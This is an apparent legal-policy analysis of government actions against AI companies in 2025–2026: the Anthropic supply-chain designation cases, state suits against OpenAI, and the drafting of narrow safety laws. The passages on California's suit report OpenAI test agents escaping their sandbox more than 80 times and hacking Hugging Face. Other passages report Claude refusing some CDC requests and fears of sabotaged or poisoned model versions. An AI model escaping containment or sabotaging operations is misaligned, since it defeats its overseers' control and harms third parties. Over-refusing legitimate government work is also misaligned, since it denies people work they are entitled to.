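In the memo, Michael described a risk that had grown during the negotiations. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, and then become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this last complaint to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.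 Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. The company estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose at least half its revenue from defense-related clients and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

### Two definitions of one term

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code came from the 2011 defense authorization act, and section 4713 of title 41 came from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table relies on Lin's quotation for section 3252 and on Bot Mutiny and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for section 4713. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.

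| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding forces | A "covered article", which includes information technology generally |
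| Effect on its function or use | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it | To surveil, "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use the power | The defense secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Where a supplier sues | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |

The actor and the last verb matter most. An "adversary" who "subverts" a system is plainly an enemy of some kind, but "any person" includes the company that made the product, and "manipulate" can describe something harmless, as when a surgeon manipulates a joint.

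Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. On that approach, "otherwise manipulate" means something like sabotage. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a person can extract data without meaning any harm, so Congress may have left motive out of the other items on purpose. The text supports both readings reasonably well.

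Both statutes also require officials to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. A broad definition need not lead to broad use of the power if courts enforce those requirements.

### The government's case

A military may refuse a supplier whose terms constrain it. Neither court doubted this, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. One good reason for the principle is that elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. Another is that if each supplier could prohibit uses that the law allows, commanders would have to remember which tools they could use for which operations.

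Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. Anthropic was offering to be flexible, but an officer facing an incoming attack could hardly wait for the company's permission.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said in a statement that WFMD carried that the military needed full access to Anthropic's models if it built them into sensitive systems.

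The government also had a technical argument. Anthropic decides in training what each new version of Claude will refuse, and nobody can inspect a model's weights and predict its behaviour in every situation. The government cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggested bad faith. Still, the incident showed that a model's training can interfere with legitimate government work.

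Finally, the department's lawyers said that cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have been enough, because the military could still receive Claude through other companies' products. Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned this concern and that the ordinary rules on barred subcontractors seemed to address it. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also contrasts the department's choice of a rarely used statute with ordinary procurement channels.

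These arguments justify refusing to buy Claude better than they justify calling Anthropic a security threat. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic stood out because it refused the contract term and publicly explained why.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the challenged measures on March 26 and gave her final judgment on August 27.

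Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. In her view, the statute concerns hidden sabotage and does not cover a company that openly insists on a contract term. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She thought treating a stubborn supplier as a potential adversary would leave almost no limit on the secretary's power.

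The technical evidence also weakened the government's case. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that a model does not change once the military has deployed it, and that the company cannot access it or switch it off. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. By the time of Lin's final judgment, the government had abandoned the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin treated this change as a sign that the original reasons were a pretext.

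Lin saw no need for a trial, holding that the measures were retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the government had not shown it would have taken them otherwise. Officials had written down much of their motive, which most people who bring such claims have to infer. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael listed its hostility in the press as a factor that had raised the risk.

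Lin's account of what would have happened if Anthropic had kept quiet is less convincing. Government lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. But Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic if it accepted them. Trump's post also complained that Anthropic was trying to make the department obey its terms of service, which suggests that the refusal mattered as well as the publicity.

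But the ultimatum also weakens the government's case, because a company likely to sabotage its models would be no safer after signing a contract. If signing would have ended the matter, Hegseth was using the designation mainly as bargaining pressure.

Lin also found a violation of due process, because the government had harmed Anthropic's reputation and barred it from federal work without first letting it respond. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The judges in that case required advance notice because officials had shown no particular need to act quickly. Notice would also have helped the Pentagon, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

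The department had skipped other safeguards in section 3252 and its regulations. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. He was required to explain this point to congressional committees, but the six identical letters he sent did not discuss it. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the department had not changed its regulations to say so.

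Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and barred agencies from carrying out the measures she had found unlawful. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

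The D.C. Circuit had seemed more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the opening of the order, which describes Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

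At oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

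On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, used broad dictionary definitions of the two disputed verbs. "Manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition of supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

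Anthropic argued that it had no back door into deployed models and no switch to turn them off. Katsas answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Lin had found this argument about future models too speculative.

The majority was also more lenient about the statute's safeguards. It let Hegseth make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's possible use of Claude. Anthropic had received no advance notice, but the majority concluded that any error was harmless because the department sent the company supporting documents on March 19, considered its reply and refused on June 3 to change the decision. An agency has little reason to hear objections before it acts if considering them afterwards is generally enough.

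The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. That finding fits the ultimatum well but is harder to reconcile with Michael's memo, which also gave the company's statements to the press as a reason.

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." An honest supplier that openly enforces its contract does not commit such acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mistakenly says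 she thought Anthropic met the definition.

Her warning is easier to assess with other suppliers in mind. The three readings would probably treat them as follows:

| Supplier's conduct | Section 3252, Lin | Section 4713, majority | Section 4713, Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides code in a router that sends data to a foreign government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Secretly trains a model to fail during operations it opposes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
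| Openly trains a model to refuse questions about making nerve agents | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Sells software that locks itself when the licence expires | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition covers much of the industry. Officials would rarely want to exclude a company over a refusal to help with nerve agents or over an expired licence, and the law still requires them to find that an exclusion is necessary. But if courts also defer to officials on that finding, a supplier's protection from exclusion depends mostly on staying on good terms with the agency.

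### Wording, deference and the record

The different definitions can explain why the two courts disagreed about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252. If Congress had repeated the words "adversary" and "subvert" in 2018, Anthropic might well have won its statutory claim in both courts.

That does not explain the constitutional rulings, because the First and Fifth Amendments are the same in both courts. Those rulings differed partly because the courts were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic, neither of which had much to do with the safety of military systems. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, dropped Claude because of the president's order. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply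 chain, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

Deference to the government probably explains most of the remaining disagreement between the courts. CCIA quotes the majority as saying that "assessments of national security" call for "more deference". Lin looked for a concrete reason to suspect sabotage and found that the government had none, while the majority asked whether Hegseth could reasonably refuse to accept that risk. Both courts knew that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, but they disagreed about how much evidence officials needed before treating this as a danger.

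Judicial deference helps the government more when a statute's definition is broad. Lin said that the government had not satisfied section 3252 even with "maximum deference", because that section required it to point to a risk of subversion by an adversary. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, the government had to show only that Anthropic could control what its product would do. Anthropic could hardly deny that, so a court had little to check.

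The majority's weakest point is its holding that the need to move quickly excused the lack of an earlier hearing. The department had allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still trying to reach a contract the day Anthropic received the designation. Allowing a few days for a written reply would have done little harm.

The government's later conduct also casts some doubt on how much it feared sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Officials could answer that searching software for flaws is less dangerous than directing weapons. But Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the apparent change.

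### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

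Outside lawyers have given reasons to take the petition seriously. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full rehearings are rare, though, and three cases are limited evidence for this prediction.

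The D.C. Circuit had apparently not ruled on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20. The section 4713 designation remains in force until it does, so Lin's judgment has not reopened the Pentagon's supply chain to Claude. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit rules.

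## Consumer, nuisance and executive powers used on AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's designation could keep Anthropic out of military work, but AI companies also sell to the public. State attorneys general, most of them elected, can sue any company that does business with their residents. They rely on consumer protection and public nuisance laws written long before chatbots existed. At least ten states sued OpenAI under such laws between June and November 2026. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general cited one of these laws to question chatbots' opinions of President Trump. The White House also issued orders that year against "woke AI" and "onerous" state AI laws.

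These powers all depend on very broad terms, so it is worth asking of each use whether officials treated similar companies alike, whether they gave a politically neutral reason, and whether a court reviewed what they did.

### What the three terms require

Most state consumer laws follow the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would judge unfairness by whether a practice offended public policy, was immoral or unscrupulous, and substantially injured consumers. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising to children, and Congress curbed its powers in response. In 1994 Congress wrote a narrower test into the statute. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

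Florida's courts kept a version of the older test. Under that version, as quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is also "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Because of the "or", a practice could in principle be unfair without injuring anyone. Florida also argues that OpenAI's conduct meets the federal test.

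California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to consumers. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, while others require a link to a policy in a specific law. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff sue under the UCL for a breach of another statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed customers to base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law itself.

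"Deceptive" has the most settled meaning of these terms. In Florida it covers a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. California's term "fraudulent" has a similar meaning, and the state doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Companies usually answer that a phrase such as "safety is core to our mission" is too general for a reasonable person to rely on.

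Public nuisance began as an English offence used against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. In California, a public nuisance must be a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a considerable number of people. Florida's complaint defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health".

Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier, and they later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer, holding that the law does not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products.

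| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue under the consumer law | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Attorney general, local prosecutors, and private parties harmed by the practice |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2,500 per violation | $10,000 per wilful violation |
| Other consumer law remedies | Injunctions and repayment | Injunctions, repayment and damages |
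| Who can sue over a public nuisance | Public officials, and private parties with a special injury of their own | Broadly the same |
| Nuisance remedies | An order to end the nuisance or pay for ending it | The same |

Private plaintiffs use these laws against AI companies too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a UCL claim by a woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions.

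The maximum penalty per violation is $2,500 in California and $10,000 in Florida, which is small beside the penalties in the frontier AI laws. The total depends on how a court counts violations. A court could count a single advertisement as one violation, or it could count each user who was misled. With a million misled users, the second method would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion in California and $10 billion in Florida. Judges usually impose much less than the maximum, but a company negotiating a settlement can't be sure which method a judge will choose.

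### Florida's suit

Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and collected data from children under 13, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. He wants Altman to be personally liable, partly for allegedly releasing the model GPT-4o without sufficient safety review.

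The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. It shows how little the open-ended terms constrain a prosecutor. Uthmeier's lawyers list the same ten practices, almost word for word, under "unfair", "immoral" and "unconscionable". The practices range from failing to warn of dangers to pretending to have human emotions. The mens rea requirement for penalties is also weak, because a violation counts as wilful if the company "should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

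One count relies on a more precise standard than "immoral", because OpenAI can look up what the standard requires. Florida argues that violating the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is an unfair practice under Florida law. The act requires an online service to get parents' verifiable consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13. Florida disclaims any federal claim, probably to keep the case in state court.

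Uthmeier sued one company, although other chatbots also give dangerous advice. But his stated reasons, which concern deaths, children and false advertising, are politically neutral, and ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute calls the suit a likely "plaintiff's playbook" for later suits that also shows lawmakers which chatbot problems might need a statute.

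### The eight states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The privacy lawyer Cobun Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the suits all allege OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and letting harm to minors spread.

Arizona's counts give a good idea of the range. The state alleges that OpenAI:

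- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight
- hid design features, such as flattery and a humanlike manner, that make users dependent
- released an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- failed to secure its testing environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers

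The last of these has little to do with a person's decision whether to use a chatbot. Arizona can include it because its consumer law covers omissions, which lets the state present a security failure as something the company should have disclosed to its customers.

Some states also cite narrower statutes. Arkansas cites its law protecting minors' privacy, and Montana cites a privacy law that requires consent for design features that significantly extend a minor's use of a service. Iowa cites harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties under state law.

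Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and so were all 15 in the Iowa-led coalition that questioned OpenAI about its security in August. The eighth, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat, as is Rob Bonta, who sued in California a month later, so a purely partisan motive is unlikely. Zweifel-Keegan sees the suits as part of a trend of Republican attorneys general suing technology platforms, especially over children, and compares them with the states' earlier action against Meta over social media.

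In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, about chatbots' harmful and delusional answers. The eight states sued only OpenAI, although the FTC reportedly sent demands for documents to both OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. OpenAI is the best-known chatbot company, so it may have caused the most harm in those states, but suing it also brings the most publicity.

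According to Zweifel-Keegan, the states want not only money but also injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Florida has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models, according to a Reuters report he cites. One state trial judge could therefore affect research that OpenAI does for customers everywhere.

### California's suit

Bonta filed California's suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the July incident in which the company's experimental agents broke into another company's systems. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable".

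California Attorney General Bonta makes two main claims against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. His complaint states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

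California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and a court order making the company change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The deception claim is more conventional. A court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, if the promises were specific enough. The nuisance claim would extend the law further. California has to show that the testing substantially interferes with a considerable number of people, and a break-in at one company does not obviously do so. The 80 incidents help California's case, but it is unclear from the figure alone how many reached anyone outside OpenAI.

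The UCL covers "unlawful" practices, so Bonta could have based a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The complaint's title page cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, and its introduction bases the case on misleading statements and unsafe testing without mentioning SB 53. SB 53 is not the foundation of the case, though the detailed claims could still allege a violation of it, because a plaintiff need not list every statute underlying a UCL claim on the title page.

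Bonta had good reason to look beyond SB 53. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 also sets no standard for how securely a developer must test. In February, when a watchdog first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

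OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, according to Constantin, and Bonta has sued neither company. But those escapes may not have done similar damage. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

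Bonta's office gave a neutral reason in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. There is also little sign of an old grudge. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to his concerns about children, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). His office has also used the UCL outside the AI industry, against Hyundai and Kia, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*.

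As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these ten suits. A state that sues has to persuade a judge before it can impose a penalty or change how the company works. Anthropic had no such protection against the Commerce Department's export letter, which took effect within hours.

### Missouri's questions about the president

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He relied on a test in which someone asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. By his account, three ranked Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey suggested this might break the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which bans deception and unfair practices in selling goods and services. He demanded internal records about how the companies designed their chatbots to treat political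 subjects.

The act does not define political bias, so Bailey had to treat an answer he disliked as possible evidence of deception. A company that advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly training it to disparage one party might well deceive its customers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion that nobody can prove false. Bailey had no document showing that any company had ordered the result, and he was demanding records to find out whether one existed.

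This inquiry is weakest on equal treatment. Bailey apparently chose the four companies based on their chatbots' answers. Two of the six chatbots had not ranked Trump last, and Bailey sent their makers no letter. He did send one to Microsoft, although press reports identified its chatbot as the one that had refused to rank anybody. His stated reason, that consumers deserve accurate information, is neutrally worded, but he applied it to a question about his own party's president.

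The companies could have challenged Bailey's demands in court. In May 2025, in *Media Matters v. Paxton*, the D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the Texas attorney general, who had used a consumer protection law to demand records from a group that had criticised the social network X. The judges held that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. None of the four companies appears to have sued Bailey, and his inquiry seems to have produced no lawsuit. He left office that September for a senior post at the FBI. The inquiry could still have influenced the companies, because answering such a demand costs money and a company can avoid the next one by making its chatbot's answers about the president more favourable.

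### The "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its working definition consists of two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

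The word "intentionally" makes intent a requirement, and vendors can comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model and their test results. The order also directs officials to allow for technical limits. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that was much narrower than the order's title suggests. It relied largely on paperwork, with vendors supplying a usage policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

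The principles apply to every vendor, so on paper the government treats similar companies alike. Accuracy is a neutral reason to choose one chatbot over another, and the government can decide what kind to buy. But the only ideology the order names is one its author opposes. Its examples include unconscious bias and systemic racism but no concepts from the right. An official who wants to reject a vendor could find a suspect answer from almost any model, and the order has no numerical test of neutrality the vendor could cite in its defense.

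Losing a dispute could also be expensive for a vendor, because contracts must require it to pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract over a breach the vendor failed to fix.

Courts might limit the order if agencies used it to control what companies tell the public. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that required groups to adopt the government's view on prostitution. A company that trains one model for all its customers could argue that a federal purchasing rule has a similar effect. No court appears to have tested that argument against this order. When Trump called Anthropic "woke" in 2026, the Pentagon excluded the company under the supply chain statutes rather than the order.

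### The order against "onerous" state laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which is aimed at states, not companies. It required the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

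The order defines "onerous" only by reference to its policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It requires the list to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in a way that would violate the Constitution. The disclosure category is circular, since only a court can say whether a disclosure law is unconstitutional. Officials could put SB 53 on the list or leave it off without contradicting the order.

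Its only named example was Colorado's 2024 act, which it said might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In April it moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado then replaced the act, so the court never ruled on whether the original was unlawful.

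The administration gave a neutral reason, that companies struggle to obey 50 sets of rules, and many firms of all political leanings agree. It is harder to judge whether the administration treats similar states alike. Colorado's act was unusually broad, which is reason enough to start there, but a Democratic legislature passed it. Courts provide a real check, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law and the task force has to win its cases. The threat to withhold broadband money can bypass that check, because a state might weaken a lawful statute to keep the money without any court review.

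The order could also force attorneys general to rely even more on "unfair", "deceptive" and "nuisance", a result its supporters would dislike. This would happen if courts or Congress removed the states' AI statutes but left their general consumer laws in place.

### Notice, and harms that narrow laws miss

California Attorney General Rob Bonta warned the industry in two 2025 advisories on how existing state law applies to AI, and he maintained that companies must obey that law however fast the technology develops. Developers can learn from this that California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) applies, but not how strong a testing environment has to be.

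American courts have not required much more notice than this in civil cases. The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham for unfairly weak security after hackers broke into its systems three times and stole customers' card details. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the company had enough notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. A developer that keeps testing after its agents have repeatedly escaped would struggle to win with the same objection.

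Courts have been stricter about remedies. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. California's courts need not follow that decision, but OpenAI could use its reasoning against an injunction that merely required adequate safeguards.

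The case for using general laws is strong where a harm is real and no specific statute covers it. SB 53 concentrates on deaths and billion-dollar losses, and within seven months of its taking effect, a model under test carried out a cyberattack that it did not cover. Consumer laws also apply to carmakers and hotels, so legislators cannot have drafted them to hurt one AI company. General laws give companies the most warning when officials rely on deception, because a company can check its promises before it publishes them. They give the least when officials rely on "immoral" conduct or "annoyance to the community".

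A legislature can later fill the gap with a more precise rule. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This standard is far easier to apply than "public nuisance". It would also suit OpenAI, which can afford the monitoring more easily than a smaller rival can. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, made this point in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) but accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

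## Drafting AI safety duties that are narrow and hard to misuse

OpenAI's proposal to California replaced a vague standard with a description of the behaviour developers should watch for. A legislature can treat a whole safety law the same way. Take an invented clause:

> No person shall deploy an AI system that poses an unreasonable risk.

Real bills have come fairly close to this. The final text of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk that a model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

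Suppose 1,000,000 people and organisations in a state deploy AI systems, 2,000 of them train their own general-purpose models, and 15 of those have used more than 10^26 operations on a single model. Officials could accuse any of the million under this clause, from a clinic with a scheduling chatbot to the largest developer, because nobody knows which risks are unreasonable until a court decides. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a law works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, and the redraft starts by identifying the actor.

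### 1. Name the actor

> A developer shall not train, test or release a general-purpose AI model that poses an unreasonable risk. "Developer" means a person or company that trains such a model, not one that uses or adapts someone else's.

The clause now covers 2,000 developers. It also covers testing, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. It leaves out the employer with the ranking spreadsheet, whose position under Colorado's 2024 act was unclear.

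The term "general-purpose" also needs a limit. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has published a model liability bill that excludes systems meant only for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment". This exclusion clearly covers a chess program, but lawyers could argue about a coding assistant. Officials would have to settle such cases, and they would still decide what is unreasonable. The clause also no longer applies to someone who strips the safeguards from an open model, although other laws may apply to what that person does next.

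### 2. Set a threshold and a rule for updating it

> This act applies only to a developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A state standards agency may change this number once a year, after public comment, and may at most halve or double it.

That leaves 15 developers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares five things a definition could measure:

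| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | It stands in for capability, which itself stands in for risk |
| Capability | It stays accurate as training methods improve | It is hard to measure, and only possible after training |
| Risk | It can leave out capable models that are harmless | It is even harder to measure than capability |
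| Novelty | Models drop out once regulators understand them | Someone has to decide when that has happened |
| Deployment | The number and type of users indicate some harms | It says too little to work alone |

Novelty has a precedent in US chemicals law, which treats any substance missing from an official list as new and requires a licence to make it. But of the five criteria, only training compute lets developers reliably know whether they are covered before they begin. Under the first version of SB 1047, they had to predict benchmark scores to find out. With a compute threshold, officials can't choose who is covered this year, though the standards agency can influence who is covered next year.

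### 3. List the harms

> "Unreasonable risk" means a risk that a model will, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, cause more than $1 billion of property damage, or get past a technical security control on a computer system without its owner's permission.

The first two harms follow SB 53. The third would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover. It refers to a technical control so that breaking a website's written terms does not count. *Van Buren* left open whether breaking such terms counts under the federal computer crime law. Unlike the list in SB 1047, this one has no final category for harms "of comparable severity".

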